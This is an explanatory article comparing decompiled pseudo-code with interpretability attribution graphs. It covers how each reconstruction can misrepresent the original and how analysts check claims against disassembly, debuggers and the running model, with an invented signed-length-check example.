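# Checking claims from decompiled code and attribution graphs against the original program or model

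## What decompilers and attribution graphs reconstruct

Decompilation recovers readable, higher-level code from a compiled program. Malware analysts and vulnerability researchers depend on it because they usually don't have the source code of the programs they study. Circuit tracing is a newer technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a language model to a particular output.

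Pseudo-code (the C-like text that a decompiler prints) is a reconstruction of a compiled program, and an attribution graph is a reconstruction of a trained network. Both are easier to read than the original but can be wrong about it. An analyst might conclude from pseudo-code that a function sends a password file to a server, or a researcher might conclude from a graph that "Texas" is an intermediate step on a model's way from "Dallas" to "Austin". Either claim is only about the reconstruction until someone checks it against the original.

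### From source code to pseudo-code

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions, which are numeric codes for small operations such as loading eight bytes from an address, adding the values in two registers (the processor's own storage slots), or jumping to another instruction if a result was zero. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes how the compiler checks the source, translates it into an intermediate form, optimises that form, generates instructions from it and links the pieces into an executable file.

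Compilation removes most of what helps a person follow a program, because the processor doesn't need it. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists variable names, function names, comments and much of the type information among the losses. Type information specifies whether a value is, say, a whole number, a piece of text or an address. Loops and if-statements become jumps, and a record with named fields survives only as memory accesses at certain distances from a starting address. Optimisation obscures the original program further, since the compiler may copy one function's body into another (inlining), repeat a loop's body to save jumps (unrolling), or reorder instructions to suit the processor.

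Different source programs can compile to the same instructions (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*), so no method can determine which one was the original. A decompiler can aim for readable code that behaves like the program.

The first step is disassembly, which writes the machine instructions out as text, close to one line per instruction. Decoding a single instruction is nearly a lookup, but finding the instructions is harder. According to *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), disassemblers rely on heuristics and data-flow reasoning to locate code, function boundaries and the targets of jumps that the program calculates as it runs. The decompiler then lifts the instructions into an intermediate form that spells out every effect on registers and memory. From this it maps which stretches of code can follow which, traces how values move, infers variables and types, fits the jumps into loops and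 conditionals, and prints the result.

Decompilation dates from the 1960s, when people wanted to move programs between incompatible machines. Cristina Cifuentes gave the process its standard structure in a 1994 thesis. The commercial Hex-Rays decompiler made C-like pseudo-code the norm from 2007. The US National Security Agency's Ghidra, open source since 2019, made a decompiler of similar standing available to everyone.

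*A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) shows a small function beside its decompiled form. The function fills in a record that a program later uses to encode data.

| Programmer's source | Decompiler's output |
|---|---|
| `encoder->ptr = buffer;` | `*((_QWORD *) a1) = a2;` |
| `encoder->end = buffer + size;` | `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2;` |
| `encoder->added = 0;` | `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 16)) = 0LL;` |
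| `encoder->flags = flags;` | `*((_DWORD *) (a1 + 24)) = a4;` |
| (returns nothing) | `return result;` |

In the right-hand column, the distances 8, 16 and 24, the addition, and the sizes of the writes (eight bytes for a `_QWORD`, four for a `_DWORD`) come almost directly from the instructions. The decompiler supplied the placeholder names `a1` to `a4`. It also gave the first three arguments the same type, a large whole number, although two of them are addresses.

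The last row shows an error. Machine code doesn't record whether a function returns a value. By convention, a function leaves its return value in a particular register, so the decompiler has to infer whether the number there is a result or a leftover, and here it inferred incorrectly. Dramko and colleagues call errors that change the meaning correctness issues, as distinct from readability issues, where the code means the same thing but is hard to follow.

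Readability problems in decompiled code tend to be easy to see. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) describes conventional pseudo-code as full of visible gaps where analysis failed, including placeholder types such as `undefined4`, invented names such as `uVar1`, raw offsets and strings of `goto` statements. Decompilers built on language models fill these gaps with plausible names and tidy structure. Kohli and colleagues warn that the fluent result can also change what the code does, with no visible sign of where.

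### Features and the cross-layer transcoder

A neural network never had source code, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the training data, and nobody writes down a procedure. Dramko and colleagues could compare a decompiled function with the programmer's version and mark the differences, but an interpretability researcher has no source code to compare with.

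Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produce one token at a time. Each token position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many neurons to process the information at each position separately.

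Researchers can learn only a limited amount by reading a model's neurons directly. Neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron is active for several unrelated things (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). This probably happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

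The common way round this is to train an auxiliary network, a transcoder, that imitates an MLP layer with units that are easier to describe. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the simple form, which handles one MLP layer:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the MLP layer and $\hat{h}'$ is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's output. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, and training and the function $f$ keep most of its entries at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. Many features have a describable meaning, such as a place name or a particular grammatical situation.

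Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work at the AI company Anthropic and use a larger variant, the cross-layer transcoder. A feature in it takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

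where JumpReLU sets to zero any value below a learned threshold. The reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

so the estimate for layer 3, for example, adds up contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimises the squared gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps few features active at once. The penalty is there for the human reader's sake. It has no counterpart in how the original came to compute what it computes.

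The cross-layer design makes the diagrams shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another in sequence, but the cross-layer version does not. If the original model does work that way, the shorter diagram misrepresents it.

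### From transcoder to attribution graph

A researcher can use a trained cross-layer transcoder to build a replacement model, a copy of the network in which the transcoder's reconstructions replace every MLP output and the attention layers stay the same. Running this model is a demanding test of the transcoder, because it was trained on activations from the original network. In the replacement model, errors in earlier reconstructions distort the inputs to its later layers, and the errors compound.

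Ameisen and colleagues ran the test on a small 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, the next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They kept only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, which excludes its mistakes and the trivial cases. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes easy tokens. The choice of model, transcoder and prompts also matters a lot. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from its own tasks.

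Half the answers wrong is too many for a tool meant to explain the original, so the next step gives up generality for accuracy. For one chosen prompt, the researcher runs the original and records its attention patterns, the scaling factors that its normalisation steps applied, and its true MLP outputs. The local replacement model is the replacement model with those attention patterns and scaling factors frozen in place and with a correction added at every layer and token position:

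$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

Since $\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$, every internal activation and the output now equal the original's on that prompt. This match follows from the arithmetic, so it would hold for any transcoder, however poor. Even if every feature were inactive, the corrections would supply the MLP layers' entire output, and the model's output would still match exactly.

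An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on its one prompt. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the active features at each position, for the candidate output tokens and for the corrections. The strength of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

the source's activation times a weight that sums up every direct route from the one to the other, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. A source with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2. Because attention and normalisation no longer vary, these contributions simply add: a feature's input, before its threshold applies, is the sum of the edges coming into it. Hanna and Ameisen stress that the edge values are exact, given the frozen quantities. They are exact for the local replacement model, though, and whether the original has the same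 dependencies is a separate matter.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, each standing for whatever the features failed to reproduce at one layer and position. Error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues write "pop out of nowhere", have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher following a path backwards has to stop there. They are usually a minor problem, but sometimes they obscure much of the graph. In one example, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input.

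Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It scores each node by its total direct and indirect influence on the output, then drops the lowest-scoring nodes. On one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a setting that pruned less left 236. Completeness, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still shown, was 0.70 for the default graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

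Researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the simplified graph, a "Dallas" supernode fed a "Texas" one, which joined with "capital" to promote "Austin". Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

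Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" but did not show how the model chose 1945. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, now offers a version for one small Qwen3 model that adds interpretable units for attention, following work by the OpenMOSS group.

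### How much the features capture

The share of the computation that error nodes account for depends on how well the transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger and more useful model, the error was 21.7% with 235 features active per token, even though its transcoder had 30 million features, three times as many.

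Later work on open models has reported broadly similar results. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a public library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports that these transcoders explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues compared four designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, and the best left 27.07% of the variance unexplained. The measures and networks differ from those used in 2025, so the results do not support a ranking.

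An average like this doesn't show which layers have the largest errors. In the Qwen3 network, a design that gave every layer the same number of active features left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19 of 36, but under 4% in the last layer. The improved design reduced the unexplained variance in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that abstract features, which take the most effort to label, are common in the middle layers of their own models. If the same is true of Qwen3, the reconstruction is least accurate around the layers researchers most want to understand.

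Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained share by about 11% of its value. At that rate, halving the unexplained share would take about 70 times as many features.

Modest errors at each step also add up along a path. Over 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues measured an average completeness score of 0.902, which means that about nine-tenths of the input to important nodes came from features or tokens. The replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes, was 0.617. More than a third of the influence therefore came from error nodes, which nobody could interpret.

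### A stand-in beside an original that still runs

Malware analysts and interpretability researchers both work from a reconstruction because the original is too laborious to read, but they can still check their claims against it. The analyst can go back to the instructions or run the program, and the researcher can run the network, change an internal value and observe the effect. Only people with access to Anthropic's internal systems can do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic has released a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weights models, so outsiders can check those graphs against the models.

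A doubtful line of pseudo-code is easier to check than a doubtful feature in an attribution graph, because the line usually corresponds to a few instructions with documented meanings, while the feature corresponds to neurons that each represent several things at once.

The corrections in a local replacement model guarantee that it matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph has the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with zero error on all its training data might have learned a different function, one whose outputs differ from the original's on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, a decompiled function can return the right value on every input an analyst tries and still mishandle a length that none of those inputs reached. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which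 produce the same sorted list through quite different steps.

Olah's preliminary note also contains an example small enough to inspect completely. The original function takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number. Olah trained a transcoder on it with data in which one list, three ones followed by zeros, kept recurring. The transcoder learned a single feature that responds to that whole list and outputs all of it. This feature gives the right output on the recurring list and incurs a lower sparsity penalty than three separate features would. The original has no such feature and computes each output only from the corresponding input. Lowering the first number therefore changes only the first result in the original, but in the transcoder it also changes the second and third.

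## Checking pseudo-code against the disassembly

An analyst who doubts a line of pseudo-code can read the instructions it came from. Hex-Rays and Ghidra both record which instructions each line covers, so the analyst can jump from the line to them in the disassembly. A line such as `if (len > 64) return -1;` usually comes from three or four instructions. The analyst works out what they do and checks whether the line means the same thing.

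Most of this work concerns details that are explicit in the instructions but depend on types in C. On the x86-64 processors in most PCs, the register's name shows the width of a value. `rdx` holds eight bytes, `edx` is its lower four and `dl` its lowest one. The instruction `movsx` widens a number and preserves its sign, while `movzx` fills the new space with zeros. A comparison, `cmp`, works the same way for signed and unsigned numbers, but the conditional jump after it treats them as signed if it is `jg` or `jl` (greater, less) and as unsigned if it is `ja` or `jb` (above, below). In C, this information is in the variable's declaration, which may be a hundred lines away, and in pseudo-code the decompiler guessed that declaration.

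### Defects that change the meaning

Dramko and colleagues distinguish between correctness and readability issues in pseudo-code, which helps an analyst decide which oddities are worth checking against the disassembly. Their taxonomy has 15 top-level categories and 52 labels in all.

Most of the categories only slow the reader down, and a patient analyst still reaches the right answer. For example, pseudo-code may have pointer arithmetic where the source named a field, a `for` loop where it had a `while` loop, or the number 2685 where it had a two-character string. Fewer categories can change a conclusion, and these mainly cover missing code, expressions that compute something else (including calls with the wrong arguments) and incorrect return behaviour. Dramko and colleagues counted some of these errors in the output of four decompilers, including the open-source RetDec and angr, on 25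 functions.

| Defects found in the same 25 functions | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | RetDec | angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression not equivalent to the source | 9 | 2 | 28 | 52 |
| Extra arguments in a call (included above) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| Return value where the source has none | 11 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| No return value where the source has one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The sample is too small to rank the tools firmly, and it contained no deliberately obfuscated programs, which malware analysts meet all the time.

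If a decompiler mistakes an array of four-byte integers for an array of single bytes, it may print the index as `(4 * a2) * i`, which is correct for bytes. If an analyst then corrects the type by hand in the printed code but leaves the index alone, the code becomes wrong, because C multiplies the index by four again. Entering the new type in Hex-Rays avoids this error because the tool regenerates the function.

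When language models tidy pseudo-code, they remove readability defects that could warn a reader of errors. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had a model rewrite Ghidra's output, and a second model's rating of its usefulness rose from 1.46 to 4.89 out of 5. Asjad then scrambled the variable names in the input so that a reader could no longer follow a value from one line to the next. The quality of the recovered names barely changed, and the output looked as good as before. The model may have worked from the operations and the shape of the loops, which survived the scrambling. Still, a convincing name is poor evidence that the model followed the data behind the name.

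### Signedness, width and direction

Pseudo-code with a wrong type can look tidier than a correct version. In an example from *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, a function checks five signed numbers in turn and returns the position of the first that is not greater than zero. The angr version is a clean chain of conditions, but it declares all five numbers unsigned. An unsigned number fails the check only if it is zero, so −5 passes. Ghidra's version has an assignment inside a condition and is much harder to read, but it is correct. In the disassembly, a signed jump such as `jle` after a comparison with zero would show that angr's type is wrong.

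Decompilers can also get constants wrong. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) traces a case in which Ghidra printed a test against 128 as a test against −128. Ghidra started with the correct condition, 128 ≤ x. One simplification rule rewrote it as 127 < x, and another shortened the constant to one byte because 127 fits in a signed byte. A later pass reversed the condition to x < 128 to make the branch easier to read, but left the constant at one byte, where the bit pattern for 128 means −128. No signed byte is smaller than −128, so a reader would conclude that the guarded code can never run. Disabling either simplification rule removed the error.

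In a second case from the same study, a function tested one bit of a 64-bit number by shifting a 1 into position, but Ghidra printed the 1 as a 32-bit constant. For an input of 48, the real program finds the bit set, while the pseudo-code shifts a 32-bit number so far that C does not define the result. The error is visible in the disassembly, where the shift uses the 64-bit register `rax` and not the 32-bit `eax` that the pseudo-code implies.

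Yang and Nagy, in *BIN2WRONG* (2025), collected 64 publicly reported errors of meaning in mainstream decompilers. In one, Ghidra swapped the operands of the floating-point comparison `FCOMP`, so the pseudo-code showed the code behind the branch running under the wrong conditions. An analyst can catch this by writing down, from the instructions alone, which value must be larger for the jump to happen, then checking the pseudo-code against it.

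### Arguments and return values

Machine code doesn't list a function's parameters, so the caller and the function rely on a convention for where to put them. On 64-bit Linux, the first six arguments that are whole numbers or addresses go into `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx`, `rcx`, `r8` and `r9`, and the result comes back in `rax`. Windows uses different registers, so a tool that assumes the wrong convention attaches the wrong values to a call. To check a call, the analyst reads backwards from the `call` instruction to find which of these registers the caller fills. Inside the called function, any argument register that the code reads before writing to it is probably a parameter.

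Zou and colleagues found that Ghidra showed `decode_text_chunk`, which has three parameters, as taking none. They traced errors of this kind to debugging records, which compilers can leave in a program to help programmers. Some of the records contradicted one another, and Ghidra failed to match others to the right function. Turning off the rule that reads these records fixed 26 functions. An analyst would normally trust a function's parameter list more when the file contains debugging records, but here the records caused the errors.

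Return values can lose a part in the same way. *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) describes functions that return a record of two eight-byte values, which the calling convention places in `rax` and `rdx`. Hex-Rays sometimes treats `rdx` as scratch space and drops half the result. The disassembly reveals this error when an instruction in the caller reads `rdx` after the call, before anything else has written to it. Ghidra's errors are sometimes visible in the pseudo-code alone, where it declares that a function returns nothing but assigns the function's result to a variable elsewhere.

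Optimisation makes this harder, because a compiler that controls both the caller and the called function can ignore the calling convention. Yang and Nagy list reports of Ghidra failing to recover the convention in programs that Microsoft's compiler had optimised across files, and of angr failing to do so in programs built with GCC's most aggressive optimisation setting.

### Calculated jumps and missing code

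An analyst can check a wrong line of pseudo-code against the disassembly. To find code that the decompiler left out, the analyst has to start from the disassembly and look for instructions with no corresponding line in the pseudo-code.

Decompilers often have trouble with switch statements. A compiler often turns a large one into a jump table, a list of addresses from which the program picks one as it runs. Yang and Nagy call `switch` one of the hardest structures for every decompiler, and report cases where blocks of code became unrecoverable. If a decompiler can't recover the table at all, it usually leaves a warning or a strange call through a pointer. Recovering only some of the entries is more dangerous, because the pseudo-code then looks complete. In malware that carries out numbered commands from a server, each missing entry could be a capability that the analyst leaves out of the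 report.

The instructions before the jump usually give the size of the table. If the program compares the command number with 7 and uses `ja` to skip the table when the number is higher, the table has eight entries, for 0 to 7. The analyst can count the cases in the pseudo-code and look up any that are missing.

Decompilers can also drop conditions. Zou and colleagues show a function that compares a word with each entry in a list and returns the matching one. angr kept the call that does the comparison but dropped the check of its result, so the pseudo-code always returned the first entry. In the disassembly, a `test eax, eax` and a conditional jump follow the call, but the pseudo-code has no matching `if`. The error came from a bug in the part of angr that inserts extra return statements to make code more readable. Because of errors like this, Gorzynski and Donaldson (2025) built FuzzFlesh,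 a testing tool focused on control flow, which found bugs that tools designed for one particular input format had missed.

Some functions, such as `exit`, never return to their caller, so a decompiler stops decoding after a call to one. If it wrongly treats another function this way, the code after each call to that function is missing from the pseudo-code. D-Helix exposed one such bug in Ghidra, which printed a bare `return` where the real function continued. The analyst can check the bytes after the `call`. If they form sensible instructions, especially ones that use the call's result, and the called function contains a reachable `ret`, the decompiler stopped too early.

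Decompilers can miss exception handlers for a different reason. In C++, no jump leads to the code that handles an error. Instead, a support library looks up the handler's address in a table stored with the program when the error occurs, so a decompiler that follows only jumps and calls misses the handler. Malware authors exploit this by putting important code in a handler and then deliberately causing an error, such as a division by zero. The signs of a missed handler are blocks that no other instruction refers to but that have entries in the exception tables or, in 32-bit Windows programs, instructions that install a handler through `fs:[0]`.

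Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FidelityGPT* that even experts often cannot identify missing code and variables without the source. That is true if "missing" means missing relative to the source. But a security analyst mostly wants to know what the compiled program does, so the relevant comparison is with the program's instructions. Code that the decompiler deleted is still in the file, unlike code that the compiler deleted, which has no effect on the compiled program.

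### How often decompilers are wrong

D-Helix is the best-known attempt to measure how often pseudo-code differs from the instructions it came from. For each function, it compares the intermediate form that the decompiler made from the instructions with a recompiled version of the finished pseudo-code. It derives a formula for the return value of each version and uses a solver to check whether any input makes the two differ. Zou and colleagues ran it on about 93,000 functions that Ghidra and angr had decompiled from 2,004 programs and object files, and it flagged 4,515 of them.

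That is just under 5%, but the total includes functions that D-Helix could not compare, usually because the pseudo-code would not recompile. Among those it did compare, it flagged 443 of 36,628 from Ghidra (1.2%) and 4,071 of 15,877 from angr (26%). In a sample of 500 of the flagged angr functions, three in ten had no body, which is unlikely to mislead a reader.

The Ghidra figure probably underestimates how much pseudo-code is wrong. D-Helix compares only return values, doesn't handle floating-point arithmetic, and replaces calls to other functions with a rough approximation. It also relies on the parameters the decompiler infers for each function, which caused all the misses that Zou and colleagues found when they checked by hand. The test used Ghidra 10.0, and the developers have since fixed several of the bugs.

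Dai and colleagues tested newer versions by decompiling each function, recompiling it, putting it back into the original program and running the program's own tests. For Hex-Rays, 84.1% of functions recompiled after some automatic syntax repairs, and 17.9% of all functions then failed the tests. For Ghidra, only 49.4% recompiled and 6.1% of all functions failed. Ghidra's failure rate is lower partly because fewer of its functions reached the tests.

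Many of those failures would not have misled a reader. In one example, a function fills in a 64-byte record, which Hex-Rays showed as seven separate arrays. The logic was right, but the new compiler placed the arrays in a different order in memory, so the next function read the wrong bytes. After Dai and colleagues forced the original memory layout, most of the Hex-Rays failures disappeared, leaving failures in 3.4% of all functions. That is a better estimate of how often the pseudo-code itself was wrong, though it leaves out functions that never compiled and mistakes the tests didn't trigger.

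False alarms like these also make it harder to fix bugs. Dai and colleagues asked 18 people and three language models to fix security bugs by editing pseudo-code. Without the layout repair, both groups tended to start with a correct fix and abandon it when the tests failed, because they couldn't tell that the failure had another cause.

*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* uses a stricter test, which requires a whole program to work again after a language model has repaired the pseudo-code. The best combination of decompiler and model reproduced at least part of the original's behaviour in 22.3% of cases and its exact output in 1.2%. These rates matter for reusing the code, but they are weak evidence of how often a single line misleads a reader.

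Yang and Nagy generated test programs with six compilers and thousands of optimisation settings, and found 48 new errors of meaning in seven decompilers. Developers have confirmed 30 of them, and one led to a redesign of how the commercial tool Binary Ninja structures code. So decompilers still make this kind of mistake, and ordinary use had not revealed these. Yang and Nagy did not measure how often such errors occur.

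In a narrow setting, a proof can replace the measurement. *DeCompCert* (2026) describes a decompiler for 64-bit ARM code compiled by CompCert, a C compiler that has been proved correct. The decompiler returns a complete reconstruction only if a checker, also proved correct, accepts it. Malware authors are unlikely to use CompCert, so for now analysts need to check decompiled malware by hand.

### An invented example: a length check

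The following function is invented. It copies a name out of a network packet into a 64-byte buffer, and the packet begins with a four-byte length. Suppose that the decompiler prints this:

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, char *packet)
{
    unsigned int len = *(unsigned int *)packet;
    if (len > 64)
        return -1;
    memcpy(dst, packet + 4, len);
    return 0;
}
```

The check looks sound. `len` is unsigned, so it can't be negative, and the function rejects anything over 64. An analyst looking for vulnerabilities would move on. The instructions behind the check and the copy are these:

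```
mov     edx, dword ptr [rsi]   ; load the four-byte length
cmp     edx, 64
jg      reject                 ; signed "greater than"
add     rsi, 4                 ; skip past the length
movsxd  rdx, edx               ; widen to eight bytes, keeping the sign
call    memcpy
```

The jump is `jg`, which is signed. The compiler would have used `ja` for an unsigned check. The `movsxd` also indicates a signed length, because it preserves the sign. So the program treats the length as signed. A signed check and an unsigned check give different results for every value with the top bit set.

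| Length in the packet | As unsigned | As signed | Pseudo-code | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0x00000040` | 64 | 64 | copies | copies |
| `0x00000041` | 65 | 65 | rejects | rejects |
| `0x7FFFFFFF` | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | rejects | rejects |
| `0x80000000` | 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 | rejects | copies |
| `0xFFFFFFFF` | 4,294,967,295 | −1 | rejects | copies |

With a length of `0xFFFFFFFF`, the program compares −1 with 64, so the check passes and the copy runs. `memcpy` takes its length as an unsigned eight-byte number, so the widened −1 becomes the largest such number, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and the copy runs far past the end of the buffer. The check looks correct in the pseudo-code, so someone reading only that could miss the memory corruption.

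A decompiler could easily make this mistake. `memcpy` takes an unsigned length, so type inference marks `len` as unsigned too. The decompiler would then have to print the check as `(int)len > 64` to keep its meaning, and the error is omitting that cast.

An analyst who sees `ja` can't conclude that the source declared the value `unsigned`. Compilers often merge two signed checks, "at least 0" and "at most 64", into a single unsigned comparison, because a negative number becomes a very large one when the processor treats it as unsigned. This doesn't matter for a security claim, which depends on which values pass the check, and the instructions show that. They don't show whether an attacker can get `0xFFFFFFFF` to the check, because code elsewhere may already have rejected the packet. Running the program is the more direct way to find out.

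### Whether disassembly can be wrong

Reverse engineers' saying that pseudo-code can be wrong but disassembly cannot is very nearly true for a single instruction. But disassemblers can be wrong about where instructions begin and about whether the bytes in the file are the ones that will run.

Compilers sometimes place data, such as jump tables, between functions or even inside them. A simple disassembler such as `objdump` decodes a code section from start to finish, so it turns that data into meaningless instructions. x86 instructions are 1 to 15 bytes long, so starting at the wrong byte can also garble several real instructions that follow. IDA (the disassembler that includes Hex-Rays) and Ghidra mostly follow jumps and calls from known starting points. This avoids much of the data but can miss code that the program reaches only through a calculated address. Typical signs that data has been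 decoded as code are instructions that ordinary programs never use and reads from registers that the code never set.

Instructions can also overlap. For example, in a 32-bit program, the first two of the bytes `EB FF C0 48` form a jump that goes back one byte, to the `FF` inside the jump. The processor then reads `FF C0`, which adds one to `eax`, and `48`, which subtracts one from it. A disassembler that carries on after the jump reads `C0 48` as the start of a rotate instruction that never runs. Both readings decode the bytes correctly, and no listing that assigns each byte to only one instruction can show what the processor runs. Malware authors use such tricks to break disassembly, and an analyst can recognise them by a jump whose target lies in the middle of a listed instruction.

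Packed programs cause a larger gap between the disassembly and the code that runs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it in memory at the start of each run. The file's disassembly may show that routine accurately but contain none of the original program's code. The usual sign of packing is a tiny amount of readable code beside a large block of random-looking bytes.

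All of these errors pass into the pseudo-code, because the decompiler starts from the disassembly. An analyst who compares the two views in one tool can catch errors introduced after disassembly, such as a wrong type or a lost condition. The comparison doesn't reveal a function that the tool never found, because neither view contains it. This is a shared error, a mistake in both the reconstruction and the test meant to catch it. D-Helix likewise can't detect a mistake made in disassembly or in the translation to the intermediate form, because it treats that form as correct.

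Much of a disassembly listing is also inferred. IDA and Ghidra add function boundaries, variable names and argument labels using the same kind of analysis that produces the pseudo-code. If a wrong debugging record lists too few parameters for a function, the label above its instructions will probably repeat the mistake. The instruction names and their operands are the reliable part of the listing.

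A second disassembler from a different developer is a useful check, because any place where the two tools disagree deserves a look at the raw bytes. *DSV* tests a disassembler's output against the program itself, without assuming that any tool's version is correct. It covers eight disassemblers, including IDA, Ghidra and angr, on 102 standard Unix utilities. The errors it deals with include instructions that are missing because a tool found too few targets for a calculated jump. Two tools can easily fail on the same jump for the same reason, since the target may depend on a value that exists only while the program runs. In that case, their agreement is not evidence of where the jump goes.

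## Checking pseudo-code by running the program

Even when two disassemblers can't work out where a calculated jump goes, an analyst can run the program, stop it at the jump and read the address. Running a packed program also puts its hidden code into memory, where a disassembler can read it. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 reverse engineers retrace recent projects. Most of the engineers answered specific questions by running the program under chosen conditions.

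Running the original program tests it directly, so a mistake in the pseudo-code or the disassembly can't change the result, though the mistake can lead the analyst to test the wrong thing. Each run covers only one set of inputs on one machine.

### Breakpoints and traces

A debugger runs another program under the analyst's control. The analyst sets a breakpoint on an instruction, and the debugger halts the program whenever it is about to execute that instruction. The analyst can then read the registers and the program's memory.

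The simplest check is whether an input reaches a piece of code. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that automates this for software libraries. It runs the input with a breakpoint on the target function and records whether the breakpoint is hit. A hit proves that the input reaches the function, but after a miss, another input might still reach it.

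Breakpoints also show the values a program works with, but not their types. The numbers −1 and 4,294,967,295 have the same 32-bit representation, so the analyst still needs to read the instructions to tell them apart. Similarly, `rdi` always contains something at a call, so a value there doesn't prove that the function takes a parameter.

One vulnerability researcher in the study by Votipka and colleagues suspected that a program needed two input files, each with a particular string in its first line, to reach some risky code. She ran it in a debugger with such files and followed execution to that code. A run like this can confirm that the files are enough to reach it. To show that the strings are necessary, she would also need runs without them.

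A trace is more useful when the analyst doesn't know where to stop the program. It records the instructions, register values and memory contents of a whole run, so the analyst can start from a suspicious value and work backwards to the instruction that produced it. Traces can also expose conditions missing from the pseudo-code. In the earlier example, angr's pseudo-code always returned the first entry in a list, so a single trace in which the real function moves on to the second entry would refute it.

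Recording everything a program does slows it down, which can change its behaviour. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues studied 100,000 malware samples with PANDA, an emulator that records a run so that the slow analysis can happen later, on a replay.

### Following the length into the copy

The invented `copy_name` function rejects every length over 64 according to its pseudo-code, but its instructions use a signed comparison. To test this, the analyst supplies a packet whose length field is `0xFFFFFFFF`, sets a breakpoint at the start of the function, and steps through it one instruction at a time. The debugger would show this:

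| Instruction | State after it runs |
|---|---|
| `mov edx, dword ptr [rsi]` | `edx` = `0xFFFFFFFF` |
| `cmp edx, 64` | sign flag 1; overflow, carry and zero flags 0 |
| `jg reject` | no jump; execution continues to the copy |
| `movsxd rdx, edx` | `rdx` = `0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF` |

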